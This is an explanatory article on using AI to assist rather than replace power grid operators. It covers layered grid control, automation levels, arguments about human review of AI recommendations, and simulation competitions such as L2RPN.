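# AI as an aid to power grid operators, not a replacement: the productivity and human-in-the-loop arguments

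## How a power grid is controlled and which decisions are already automatic

An electric power grid is a network of power stations, lines, transformers and customers that has to run as a single machine. System operators monitor the grid from a control room and order actions on it. Their employers have begun to add artificial intelligence (AI) tools, mostly based on machine learning, that forecast wind and demand, warn of upcoming problems or propose remedies. Grid companies, regulators and national laboratories commonly describe the aim as augmentation, in which a person does the same job better or faster and still makes the decisions. The alternative is replacement, in which software makes the decisions instead, whether or not anyone loses a job.

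The position that AI should aid grid operators rather than replace them is hard to judge without knowing how much of a grid already runs automatically. A great deal of it does, and much of that automation is decades old.

### Balance, frequency and voltage

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so generators must produce at every instant what customers consume, plus losses. The grid's frequency shows whether generation matches demand. In a conventional power station, a heavy rotor spins in step with the alternating current, at 60 cycles a second (60 hertz, or Hz) in North America and 50 in Europe. When demand exceeds generation, the rotors supply the missing energy and slow down, which lowers the frequency across the whole interconnected grid. The U.S. Department of Energy warns that a fall below the stable range risks permanent damage to equipment and prolonged blackouts across the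 grid.

The fall is quick. Just after a generator fails, the frequency changes at roughly

rate of change = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the surplus of power (negative for a shortfall), S the total rating of the machines running, and H the number of seconds for which the energy in their rotors could supply full output. Take an invented grid with S of 100,000 megawatts (MW) and H of 4 seconds, and let it lose a 1,500 MW power station. The frequency drops by about 0.11 Hz each second. If nothing responded, it would pass 59 Hz in nine seconds, which is about long enough for a person to read the alarm.

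Frequency is practically the same everywhere on an interconnected grid, but voltage differs from one substation to the next, so operators monitor a single frequency and the voltage at many substations. Voltage problems also need local remedies. Low voltage in one area is often a sign that the lines into it are carrying too much power. If the voltage keeps falling, supply there can collapse while the frequency still looks normal.

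### The N-1 rule

Operators must keep the grid in balance and, under the N-1 rule, able to survive the loss of any single major component, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Suppose two identical parallel lines can each carry 1,000 MW. If one failed, the other would have to carry all the power, so the safe limit for the pair is about 1,000 MW, and half their combined capacity goes unused on an ordinary day.

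So the rule forbids some flows that are currently harmless. To apply it, control-room software takes the latest measurements, simulates the loss of each component in turn and lists any overloads that would result. If a component fails and the simulation was right, the grid keeps running but may no longer be N-1 secure, so operators have to adjust it before another component fails.

### Control by time scale

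Several layers of control keep the grid inside these limits, and they differ mainly in how long each has to act.

| Time | Control | Who or what decides in the moment | Who set the rule beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Milliseconds | Protective relays | A device in the substation | Protection engineers |
| Seconds | Governors on generators | A controller at each plant | Plant engineers, under grid rules |
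| Fractions of a second to seconds | Emergency schemes | Pre-programmed logic | Planners who studied the failure |
| Every few seconds | Automatic generation control | Control-centre software | Engineers and dispatchers |
| Minutes | Redispatch, switching, ordered load cuts | System operators, with dispatch software | The grid company and standards bodies |
| Hours to a day | Choice of which plants run, planned outages | Planners, with optimisation software | Regulators and market designers |

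A short circuit drives a current large enough to destroy equipment. A protective relay measures the current and voltage at its location and opens a circuit breaker when the readings match a fault. Most modern relays identify a fault in about 5 milliseconds, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Automatic Control Systems* (2021), and some newer designs need only 2. The relay acts without a human decision at the time, using thresholds and delays that engineers chose earlier, perhaps by years.

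If the fault takes out a power station, governors respond next. A governor raises a generator's output in proportion to the fall in frequency, a proportion called droop. With a droop of 5 percent, a fall of 0.1 Hz on a 60 Hz grid (0.17 percent) makes a generator add 0.17/5, or about 3.3 percent, of its rated output, which is 17 MW for a 500 MW machine. Every governor measures practically the same frequency, so hundreds of plants can share the increase without communicating. Even if all communications failed, the plants would continue from their last settings and the grid could run for a while without central control, though the risks would grow with time.

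Governors stop the fall but leave the frequency off target. Automatic generation control brings it back. North America has about 100 balancing areas, each responsible for matching its own supply and demand, and typically every four seconds the software in each one computes an area control error. Leaving out small corrections, the formula is

ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

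where B is a negative number for how strongly the area should respond, in MW per 0.1 Hz. Say an area exports 50 MW less than it promised, the frequency is 0.02 Hz low and B is −50. The error is −50 − 10 = −60 MW, and the software tells the participating generators to produce 60 MW more. Dispatchers or a market have already settled which generators take part. Nobody approves the individual signals, although an operator can suspend the program.

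Emergency schemes take harsher action. Under-frequency load shedding disconnects blocks of customers in stages. In North America it starts before the frequency reaches 59 Hz, so that power stations do not trip to protect themselves and make the shortage worse. A remedial action scheme covers one specific failure for which planners have worked out the response in advance, and it is "armed" whenever conditions call for it. The Department of Energy paper describes the one on the Pacific AC Intertie, a set of 500-kilovolt lines between the Pacific Northwest and California. If a line trips while the path is carrying heavy flows south, the scheme cuts hydroelectric output in the north and disconnects the California aqueduct's water pumps in the south. It can also switch on a 1,400 MW braking resistor, typically for half a second, to keep the northern generators from speeding up. This protection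 lets the lines carry more power in normal operation.

Such schemes work only if somebody foresaw the event. The same paper calls for research on schemes that would respond to a direct measurement, such as how fast the phase angle between north and south is changing, instead of a long list of foreseen failures.

People become involved at the scale of minutes, where they share the work with automated calculations. US markets recompute a central dispatch every five minutes, as ESIG, an association of grid engineers and planners, notes in a tutorial, and they choose which plants to start a day ahead using a calculation that includes security limits. Operators handle what those calculations miss or get wrong, along with switching, maintenance and emergencies. When supply falls short, a balancing authority (the body in charge of a balancing area) can also direct utilities to impose rolling blackouts.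 When the frequency plunges, a relay cuts off much the same customers automatically. Whether a person or a machine decides depends on the time available and whether engineers could specify the right response beforehand, not on how serious the action is.

According to the Department of Energy paper, fast controls in general act mostly on local measurements, without a view of the whole grid, while controls that have that view are slow and involve people.

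### One decision, step by step

Congestion, when planned flows would overload a line or transformer, is the most common situation in which a person decides what to do. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), who work at the French transmission operator RTE, describe how operators there handle it in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*. The numbers below are invented.

Two lines, A and B, bring wind power from the coast to a city. The forecast for five o'clock puts 700 MW on A and 500 MW on B, and both lines can carry that. But if A trips, 60 percent of its flow moves to B and the rest finds other routes. B would then carry

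500 + 0.6 × 700 = 920 MW

against an emergency rating of 850. Nothing is overloaded, and nothing will be unless A fails. The N-1 rule still obliges the operator to deal with the missing 70 MW.

Switching is usually the cheapest remedy. Opening a breaker that joins two halves of a substation changes the paths available to the current and may draw some of it away from B. Redispatch means paying one plant to produce less and another to produce more. Suppose each megawatt moved from the coast to a plant in the city takes 0.55 MW off line A and 0.35 MW off line B. The flow on B after a fault then falls by 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.68 MW per megawatt moved, so the operator needs about 103 MW of redispatch. A battery in the right place could provide part of the relief. The operator can also reduce consumption by a few percent or, as a last resort, cut customers off.

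The operator then checks the action's security by simulating it and reviewing the N-1 results again, because a switching action that relieves line B may overload a third line when a fourth fails. If it does, the operator tries another action. Marot and colleagues describe this search as mostly manual and guided by experience. The tools assess one snapshot at a time, so the operator has to work out without their help whether a remedy for five o'clock will cause trouble at seven.

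Operators must also decide when to act. Switching is quick, but starting a power station can take hours, so some remedies must start before anyone knows whether A will fail. Others can wait for the fault if B can stand the overload for long enough. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern US states and the District of Columbia, teaches its operators to judge this from a set of ratings. A line can run at its normal rating indefinitely. At its "load dump" rating it should last 15 minutes without tripping, and if the actual flow exceeds that rating, the operator has 5 minutes to bring it back under by disconnecting customers. Equipment owners supply the ratings, using PJM's method. PJM's transmission manual (2026) also contains a separate programme for managing congestion after a fault.

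Finally, the operator gives the order by calling the power station, sending it an electronic instruction, or opening the breaker by remote control. In doing so, the operator exercises decision authority, the recognised power to order an action on the grid together with the responsibility for it, as set out in grid law.

### Stages and levels of automation

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US aviation regulator, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to perform. The definition applies to individual functions, and one decision involves several. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides these functions into four types: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each type to a different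 degree.

In the congestion example, sensors and software already gather the information. Software also does most of the analysis, including calculating the 920 MW flow that first worried the operator. The choice of action is largely human. Execution is partly automatic, since a motor opens the breaker, but only after a person sends the command. An AI tool that proposed and ranked three switching actions would automate part of the third stage, choosing an action, without changing the fourth, execution.

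Engineers often describe the degree of automation within a stage using a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers all the options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 only one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person only on request, and at level 9 only if its program determines that this is necessary. At level 10 it acts without involving the person at all. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken these descriptions more seriously than anyone expected, and they are best read as rough reference points.

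The most important boundary here is between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5 there is a human in the loop, meaning no action happens until a person approves it. From level 6 there is at most a human on the loop, meaning the software acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The screens at the two levels might look almost identical, with the same recommendation and the same two buttons. But if the operator is on the phone about another fault, the action goes ahead only at level 6.

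Being on the loop also requires enough time to intervene. An operator can watch automatic generation control and switch it off if it drifts. A relay finishes acting before a person could notice the fault, so people can control it only by choosing its settings beforehand and investigating afterwards.

Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes what people do as well as taking over some of their work. They proposed judging a design by its effects on mental workload, situational awareness (understanding the grid's present state and what is likely to happen next), complacency and loss of skill. A tool can affect all of these even when a person still gives final approval. Operators who officially decide everything can therefore still develop the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who only supervise lose awareness and skill.

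### Three modes for AI, and what "replace" applies to

In a November 2024 white paper, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards, distinguished three modes for AI in the control room: active control, co-pilot and decision support. In active control, the software acts on the grid, so the person is on the loop at best. In decision support, the software only informs or recommends, which keeps the person in the loop. Co-pilot lies somewhere between, and the name doesn't specify whether the software needs approval before it acts. A co-pilot that prepares a switching sequence and waits for approval is at level 5, but one that carries out routine steps while the operator watches puts the operator on the loop.

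Decision support is also a broad label. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the company that runs most of the Texas grid, uses it for machine learning that gives operators real-time insights and recommendations. The label therefore covers both the analysis stage (insights) and the choice stage (recommendations). An operator with only two minutes to decide may have little basis for questioning a recommendation.

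Marot and colleagues want to augment operators, not replace them, and they place final responsibility with people. They also accept that some tasks could eventually be "automated away". These positions are consistent if they concern different functions. They compare the grid with railways, which grade automation from manual driving up to unattended trains. A single grade would not fit a grid, because relays and governors already run unattended, while the person choosing a remedy for line B has little more than a simulator to help.

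Whether automation would augment or replace operators therefore depends on the function. Some further automation would not take over any decision that operators make now. The Department of Energy paper foresees wide-area controls that use synchronised measurements, batteries and solar inverters to act within a fraction of a second to tens of seconds, mostly too fast for anyone in a control room to choose the response. Some distribution companies already let software reroute supply around a fault. However, a program that chose the 103 MW of redispatch and sent the instructions itself would take over a decision that a system operator makes today.

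## The argument for keeping operators in charge

A program that could choose the 103 MW of redispatch for lines A and B could easily send the instructions too. Grid companies, laboratories and researchers give several reasons for having an operator approve the instructions first.

1. Operators face more information and more decisions than they can handle unaided, and AI can relieve them.
2. AI is least reliable in rare events, when mistakes tend to cost most.
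3. Operators know things that the data leave out, such as that a hospital on the line has lost its backup generator.
4. An operator can explain a decision and answer for it afterwards, and software can't.
5. So AI should advise and the operator should decide.

NERC's 2024 white paper gives the operator the "final input". *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) calls a human-in-the-loop design essential for preventing critical failures. Its co-authors include staff of grid companies, railways and an air traffic service. Marot and colleagues want people to "remain at the center of decisions". Marot also co-wrote the 2025 paper, so the two papers aren't independent opinions.

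### What each reason supports

The claim about overload has the widest support. Marot and colleagues describe operators who watch dozens of screens and get little indication of what to do. They estimate that as the grid becomes less predictable, anticipating its problems will take 100 to 1,000 times as much data. They hope an assistant would let operators use at least twice as much of the grid's flexibility and limit the rise in operating costs to a few percent, when costs might otherwise double. These gains are targets in a design proposal, so they show what RTE's researchers want from AI more than what it can deliver.

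ERCOT also hopes AI will help operators make faster and better-informed decisions at critical moments. *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), describes calls for tools that relieve operators of some of the burden of making decisions. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Energy Department is funding tools to support operators in real time. PNNL is also testing AI with Amazon Web Services. In AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*, a PNNL engineer says the aim is to "augment human oversight" without giving operators too much information.

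But overload is a reason for any kind of help, including software that takes some decisions away from operators, as automatic generation control did long ago. The choice between advising operators and replacing them has to rest on the other reasons.

The claim about rare events follows from how machine learning works. A model fits patterns in past examples, and those may include nothing like an ice storm that disables two substations at once. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* warns that AI could make erratic decisions in a natural disaster or another emergency that its training data barely cover. More generally, Marot and colleagues compare deep learning to the fast, intuitive side of human thinking and say that it lacks the slower side, which reasons about causes.

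That 2020 judgement was about the pattern-recognition systems of the time and may not hold for newer ones. The tools that PNNL is testing with Amazon combine learned models with explicit knowledge of how electricity flows, according to AZoM, and the physics is the same in an ice storm as in normal conditions. An event that is rare for the AI is usually rare for the operator as well. Marot and colleagues themselves say that inexperienced operators can struggle to make a good decision in time when a situation is unfamiliar, while experts may be so confident that they overlook the unusual detail. The argument favours the operator only if human performance falls less than the AI's in such events, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

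The claim about context seems more durable. Suppose software proposes disconnecting a 20 MW block of customers because that is the cheapest way to relieve an overload. The operator has just heard by phone that the hospital in that block is repairing its backup generator, which no grid measurement would show. Sometimes the software lacks a value judgement rather than a fact. RAND gives the example of an AI that improves grid performance by diverting electricity from older, less efficient homes. Mussi and colleagues accordingly rely on the AI for speed and precision, and leave people the decisions that need judgement, ethics or an understanding of the situation.

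A grid company can add a hospital's generator to a database and write a rule to protect old homes, but only after somebody notices that the software doesn't account for them. The software will still lack other local facts, which is a good reason to ask an operator whenever such facts could matter, but a weaker reason to ask about every routine adjustment.

Marot and colleagues argue that a large critical system needs coordination, responsibility and explanations, and that only people can reasonably provide them today. Mussi and colleagues add that managers and regulators may need to reconstruct a decision after an accident. But protective relays open without anyone's approval, and the engineers who chose their settings can still answer for those settings. Somebody must be accountable, but it need not be the operator on shift. A hurried operator may have no honest explanation for an action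 except that the software recommended it. The law can still hold that operator responsible, but this doesn't give them any more control over the outcome.

Operators may also lose skill over time. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, warns that less human oversight can leave people with a poorer understanding of how AI-driven outcomes affect operations. But requiring human approval doesn't prevent the out-of-the-loop problem. Marot and colleagues recommend regular training and solving problems by hand.

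All of this assumes that the operator can usually tell good advice from bad in the time available. The psychology in Marot and colleagues' own paper gives some grounds for doubt. They write that in familiar situations, slow thinking mostly "lazily accepts" intuitive judgments. They want AI to strengthen the operator's intuition and leave the final decision to slow thinking. If the habit carries over to the AI's proposals, the result would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence.

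### The case for letting software act

Supporters of more autonomy point to the same overload. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) has worked for years on "autonomous energy systems", which split central control into small, clustered decisions so that data from many devices don't overwhelm central operators. Each cluster optimises and operates itself, then coordinates with a larger network.

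*Autonomous Energy Systems*, a set of slides by Kroposki, the laboratory's head of power systems engineering, compares about 10,000 large generators, which central control can handle, with a future grid that also has about 100 million small devices, such as rooftop solar panels, batteries and appliances that can shift their consumption. His scheme recalculates the best settings every second at each level of a hierarchy. If each device instead needed one human approval a day, and each approval took ten seconds, the approvals would take a billion seconds of work a day, enough to occupy about 11,600 people around the clock.

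Kroposki said in Printed Electronics Now's *From the Bottom Up* (2019) that the future grid would be too complex for today's techniques. Distribution experts cited by Utility Dive say that utilities that fail to achieve grid autonomy could face unstable voltage and frequency, or even outages. The plainest statement of the ambition is in Microgrid Knowledge's *The Quick-Thinking, Self-Driving Energy Grid of the Future*, which reports Kroposki's view that the grid will operate without human intervention, but also calls it "mostly" self-driving. Beyond NREL, *Towards Organic Distribution Systems* (2021) proposes a research programme for local grids that configure, organise, optimise and repair themselves.

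Distance makes central approval even harder. Blue Planet Energy's *Tomorrow's Power Grid Will Be Autonomous* estimates that one Californian utility's 4 million Bay Area customers could have 20 million devices, and argues that communication delays alone would make central control impractical. Blue Planet Energy sells batteries and has an interest in an autonomous grid, but its point about delays holds for any control that must act within a second. The algorithms in NREL's *Control Algorithms for Autonomous Energy Systems* are meant to balance supply and demand every second and keep working when messages arrive late or not at all.

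Even when operators have minutes to spare, checking an AI's advice can take long enough to rule out some actions. Mussi and colleagues define a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. Say an overloaded line will heat up, sag and disconnect itself at 17:20. A power station that needs 15 minutes to respond must get its order by 17:05, while a battery that needs one minute can wait until 17:19. If the alarm comes at 17:00 and the operator spends eight minutes checking the AI's advice, it is too late to use the power station, even if the AI was right to recommend it.

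Supporters of autonomy also have an answer to the fear that unsupervised software will do something dangerous. *Assured autonomy* (2025) proposes building constraints into the software, so that any decision must keep the grid balanced, within its limits and able to survive a credible failure. Learned models can generate forecasts and explanations, while explicit optimisation enforces the constraints, and the design includes monitoring and a fallback. This offers a guarantee that a tired person reviewing decisions at night cannot match.

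Railways have something close to this. Mussi and colleagues point out that railway signalling works independently of the system that reschedules trains, so a bad rescheduling decision can't create a safety-critical situation. Grids have only a partial equivalent. A relay protects equipment by disconnecting it, which can move the overload to other lines, and a constraint checker relies on its model of the grid. If the model has the wrong rating for line B, an action can satisfy every constraint and still overload the line. But an operator who checks the action in a simulator with the same wrong rating won't catch the error either.

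Lastly, the out-of-the-loop problem is an argument against having a person merely watch. Mussi and colleagues, who support human control, fully accept this. They propose making the operator a "director" who sets goals for one or more AI agents and lets them handle the subtasks. An operator might ask for 20 percent less load in a region and leave the software to arrange it. This is arguably more meaningful control than approving actions one at a time, but the operator no longer approves each action.

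This work is still a long way from controlling 100 million devices. NREL's *Large Scale Experiments Demonstrate Advanced Controls for Autonomous Energy Systems* reports cutting the computation time of one control method more than tenfold, but NREL's *Automation Is Key to Managing a More Complex Power Grid* describes a model of a neighbourhood with 4,000 residential units, in a project due to finish in 2027. The work also mostly concerns decisions that no system operator makes today, such as when a household battery should charge.

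So the argument from scale defeats only a rule requiring human approval for every device, which nobody seriously proposes. A million batteries could follow local rules while an operator still ordered the 103 MW they jointly supplied. Many supporters of human control would accept this division. Mussi and colleagues say full autonomy may be desirable for certain tasks, and the PNNL team wants both instant local decisions and human experts in the loop. The remaining dispute is about decisions that operators make over minutes, such as which remedy to use for line B. The argument from speed is weaker for these decisions, although it will gain force if they multiply as Marot and colleagues expect. The argument that a reviewer can make a decision worse already applies to them.

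### When a reviewer makes the result worse

A simple calculation, offered as an illustration with invented numbers, shows how that can happen. Suppose the AI recommends an action and is wrong at rate e. The operator catches a wrong recommendation with probability d, and wrongly overrides a good one with probability f. There are two ways for the pair to end up with a bad action. The AI can be wrong and the operator can miss it, or the AI can be right and the operator can reject its advice. Adding the two gives

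joint error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The AI alone errs at rate e, so review helps only if

e·d > (1 − e)·f

The left side is the errors the operator removes, and the right side is the errors the operator adds. In the table, f is 0.5 percent throughout, meaning the operator rejects one good recommendation in 200.

| Situation | AI alone (e) | Operator catches (d) | Joint error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
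| Ordinary day | 2% | 50% | 1.49% |
| Ordinary day | 2% | 20% | 2.09% |
| Rare event | 10% | 50% | 5.45% |
| Rare event | 10% | 20% | 8.45% |

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 recommendations on ordinary days, of which 200 are wrong. An operator who wrongly overrides 0.5 percent of the 9,800 good recommendations adds 49 errors. If the operator also catches half of the bad recommendations, review removes 100 errors and leaves 149. If the operator catches only a fifth, review removes 40 and leaves 209, which is worse than no review. The break-even catch rate is 24.5 percent. Even a careful operator may fall below it and add more errors than they remove, because there are far more good recommendations to override than bad ones to catch.

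In rare events the break-even falls to 4.5 percent, because there are more errors to catch. This is the strongest case for keeping an operator there, since even a poor reviewer helps when the AI is bad enough. But the calculation held d and f fixed, and an unfamiliar emergency could worsen both. If f rises to 5 percent and d is 20 percent, the joint error is 12.5 percent, compared with 10 percent for the AI alone.

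By the same formula, the operator has to catch a larger share of errors to break even as AI improves. If e falls to 0.5 percent and f stays the same, that share is 99.5 percent. If e falls further, practically no reviewer can help unless wrong overrides become rarer too.

These results depend on several assumptions.

- **Every action is either right or wrong.** Real remedies can be acceptable but expensive.
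- **A caught error leads to a correct action, and a wrong override to a bad one.** In practice the operator's substitute could fail in the first case or work well enough in the second.
- **Checking takes no time.** The example of the line that disconnects at 17:20 shows why that matters.
- **All errors cost the same.** This may be the least realistic assumption for a grid.

Suppose a missed AI error overloads a line, a wrong override only makes redispatch more expensive, and the first is ten times as harmful as the second. On ordinary days, the operator with the 20 percent catch rate then prevents 40 serious errors and introduces 49 minor ones, which is clearly worthwhile. But in an emergency, an operator who hesitates over a correct recommendation to cut load could cause more damage than any mistake they would have caught.

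The comparison also leaves out operators working without AI. If they would err 4 percent of the time, an error rate of 2.09 percent with AI would be a large improvement for them, though still slightly worse than the AI alone. The claims that AI improves operators' performance and that operators worsen the AI's could then both be true.

With equal costs, the table supports selective review, in which an operator who catches a fifth of errors checks only the rare cases. This requires a person or a system to recognise a rare case as it happens. PNNL researchers trained an algorithm on data from the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of eastern North America, and compared its own confidence scores with scores derived from human experts. On average, the experts' scores predicted behaviour of the model that its own scores could not predict alone. That supports using people to judge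 when to trust a model, which is a different task from spotting one bad recommendation in the middle of a shift.

Finally, the formula describes one operator and one AI, but a real grid has many control rooms. In thousands of RAND simulations of a power grid, overall performance began to decline as more operators were given AI. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to understand their neighbours' unexpected choices. A tool that passes the test in one control room could therefore still cause problems in others.

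### What the AI adds to what the operator knows

The formula treats the operator as a checker, but operators also have information of their own, which they combine with the AI's advice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model this mathematically. Their examples come from medicine, though the model itself isn't specific to any field. For common measures of loss, including squared error, they prove that

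improvement over the person alone = value of the AI's information − penalty for misusing it

The value is how much better a perfect reasoner would do with the AI's output added to what the person already knows. The penalty is how far the person's actual decisions fall short of that perfect reasoner's. When the penalty is larger than the value, the person would do better without the AI.

An accurate AI can have little value in this sense if it uses the same flow forecasts as the operator, because much of its output repeats what the operator has already worked out. Independent evidence is far more useful, especially about rare events. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and each raise a false alarm for 1 percent of healthy people. A positive result from one alone means only a 6.5 percent chance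 of disease, but if their evidence is independent, two positives mean an 83.1 percent chance, which is enough to justify treatment.

Problems arise when people treat shared evidence as independent. Suppose an operator sees a forecast of heavy wind and worries about line B. The AI, using the same forecast, recommends action on line B, and the operator counts that as a second confirmation. Amin and colleagues call this correlation neglect. They measure the shared evidence with an overlap coefficient λ, the fraction of the AI's pieces of evidence that the person already has.

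In the detailed version of the model, the task is to estimate an uncertain quantity, such as a future flow. Precision is one divided by the variance, so higher is better. Let p be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, h that of the operator's information and a that of the AI's. The expected squared errors are

operator alone: 1 / (p + h)

AI alone: 1 / (p + a)

operator with AI: 1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p + h + a

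The last term is the cost of overlap, including double-counting. With p and h both set to 1 and λ to 0.67, one of the cases that Amin and colleagues plot, the formulas give these errors:

| AI precision (a) | Operator alone | AI alone | Operator with AI | Perfect reasoner with both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.510 | 0.487 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.427 |

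A weak AI makes the operator slightly worse, because its new information adds 0.013 and the double-counting subtracts 0.023. When the AI is as good as the operator, the pair does better than either one alone. When the AI is somewhat better than the operator, the pair still beats the operator but does worse than the AI alone. The perfect reasoner beats the operator, the AI and the pair in all three rows, so in this model AI alone wins only because people misuse its advice.

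Other amounts of overlap change the pattern. If λ is below one half, the operator always does better with the AI's help, however weak the AI is, although a strong enough AI may do better still by itself. If λ is above a limit that depends on p and h (0.75 here), the pair is never the best choice. The operator alone is then best until the AI becomes more precise than the operator, after which the AI alone is best.

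Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is "ultimately unavoidable" if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. That holds if the AI's precision can keep rising while λ stays the same, but an AI can't learn from evidence that never reaches it. Write s for λa, the precision of the evidence that the operator and the AI share. Rearranging the formulas above, AI alone beats the operator with AI only if

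s > (h/2) × (1 + h/(p + a))

The right side is always more than h/2, so the AI must share more than half of the operator's information before it can do better alone, no matter how much else it knows. If 60 percent of what the operator knows about a decision comes from phone calls, field reports and local knowledge that the AI lacks, s can't exceed 0.4h, and the operator with AI stays ahead even while double-counting. This makes the point of the hospital example more exact. The operator's advantage depends on how much of their relevant knowledge the software can't reach, and that share may shrink. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that overlap can change when an AI gains new sensors or sources. A grid company that transcribed its control-room calls and gave them to the AI would improve the advice but weaken this reason for having the operator decide.

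Based on the model, Amin and colleagues recommend keeping the operator useful by training AI to predict what people miss, which lowers the overlap, and by designing displays or operator training that reduce double-counting. A tool for line B might show that its warning rests on a wind forecast the operator has already seen and one new reading from a substation.

Applying this to a control room calls for caution. The detailed model includes only one human bias, and an operator who distrusts the AI or trusts it too much would behave differently. The model covers a single decision, so the operator never learns from experience when to discount the advice, and it doesn't penalize delay. It also measures performance by average squared error, whereas the N-1 rule exists because a grid can't tolerate certain failures, however good its average performance. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap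 in real settings to future work, and without such measurements nobody can say which row of the table applies to a given control room.

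## Simulation studies: how well AI runs a model grid

The joint-error formula starts with the rate at which software fails when nobody reviews its output. Grid companies can't measure that rate by letting an untested program control real customers' power, so most of the evidence comes from simulators.

### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) is a series of public competitions that began in 2019 and that RTE's researchers helped design. Contestants submit a program, or agent, that runs a simulated transmission grid by itself. The simulator, Grid2Op, advances in five-minute steps and calculates the flow on every line after each step.

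*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2021 round. Its grid is about a third of the IEEE 118-bus system, a standard test grid (a bus is a point where lines, generators and customers connect). An agent can switch lines in and out or rearrange connections inside a substation, which costs little. It can also redispatch power stations or curtail their output, which costs more. It can choose from more than 70,000 distinct switching actions and 20 continuous settings.

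Some of the rules imitate real equipment. The agent can rearrange only one substation per step and must wait 15 minutes before using the same equipment again. A line that stays overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnects automatically. About once a day, an "opponent" program disconnects one of ten lines for two to eight hours, and it is more likely to pick a heavily loaded one. The game ends as soon as any customer loses supply. Operating cost makes up 70 percent of the score, and the rest depends on the agent's warnings.

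An agent can't try every sequence of actions, because four in a row, each chosen from 70,000, give more than 10¹⁹ possibilities. The winner, Xd_silly, used a neural network to estimate quickly how each action would change the spare capacity on the lines. It combined promising actions into sequences of up to four and ran only the best candidates through the simulator. The runner-up, SupremaciaChina, used rules, simulation and a prepared list of effective actions, and picked the action that looked best at that moment. Both entries reused actions that the winner of the 2020 round had learned.

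The two each kept the grid running through 16 of 24 test weeks and failed in the other eight, seven of which were the same for both. Many of the failures followed an attack on a high-voltage line.

A failure in one week out of three would be intolerable on a real grid, but the simulated failure rate doesn't directly predict the real one. Lines on a real grid this small don't fail every day, and an operator in trouble can disconnect a few customers to keep power on for the rest, whereas the simulation counts any such disconnection as a failure. The paper also gives no results for human operators on the same 24 weeks, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

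### An agent that must warn before it fails

The 2021 round was designed around a person who might take over. Marot and colleagues expected operators to stay in charge for the foreseeable future, so they wanted agents that could recognise when they were about to fail. They also wanted to discourage agents from warning all the time. Their solution was to give the simulated operator a limited budget of attention:

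1. At any step, the agent may send a warning that names one of three areas of the grid.
2. A warning costs one point. Otherwise the budget grows by 1.5 points a day, up to a maximum of three.
3. An agent with less than one point can't warn.
4. If the grid collapses, a warning counts only if the agent sent it between 60 and 10 minutes earlier. The ideal is 35 minutes, which the designers chose to give an operator time to study the problem.
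5. A week without a collapse earns 100 points. A collapse with a valid warning earns up to 100, less a third if the warning named the wrong area. A collapse without one costs 200.

Suppose an agent has 1.4 points at 14:00 and warns about an overload. It then has 0.4 points and needs more than nine hours to earn another warning. If the grid collapses at 16:00, the first warning came too early to count, and the agent could not have sent a second.

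| | Xd_silly | SupremaciaChina |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weeks survived | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Failures with a valid warning | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Warnings per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with less than one point left | 1.5% | 10% |
| Actions per week | 23.5 | 26.5 |

If a person could always rescue the grid after a valid warning, the winner's eight failures would fall to three. That is an upper limit on the benefit, because nobody took over in the competition. Experiments would have to test how real people respond to such warnings.

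The details are less encouraging than the totals. Of the seven failures without a valid warning, six had their last warning only ten minutes before the collapse, and the other had its last warning 75 minutes before. The published scores also imply that eight of the nine valid warnings named the wrong area. The scores fit a penalty that grows with the square of the timing error, not the linear one printed in the paper. Marot and colleagues think that in two of the weeks both agents got the timing right partly by luck, because the agents ran out of budget at the right moment and couldn't warn again.

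The winning agent sent 0.63 warnings a day, or roughly 80 over the whole test, and an operator would have had to look at all of them. Only five of its failures came with a valid warning, though some of the other warnings may have concerned real dangers that the agent then averted. Marot and colleagues concluded that neither agent was trustworthy enough yet.

A further experiment suggests that good warnings are harder to produce when an agent searches hard for remedies. The researchers attached a simple rule to one such agent and to another that never acted. The rule issued a warning whenever one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It produced valid warnings in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios for the passive agent but only 10 for the active one. A better rule, which also used simulations of losing each line the opponent might attack, raised these counts to 21 and 13.

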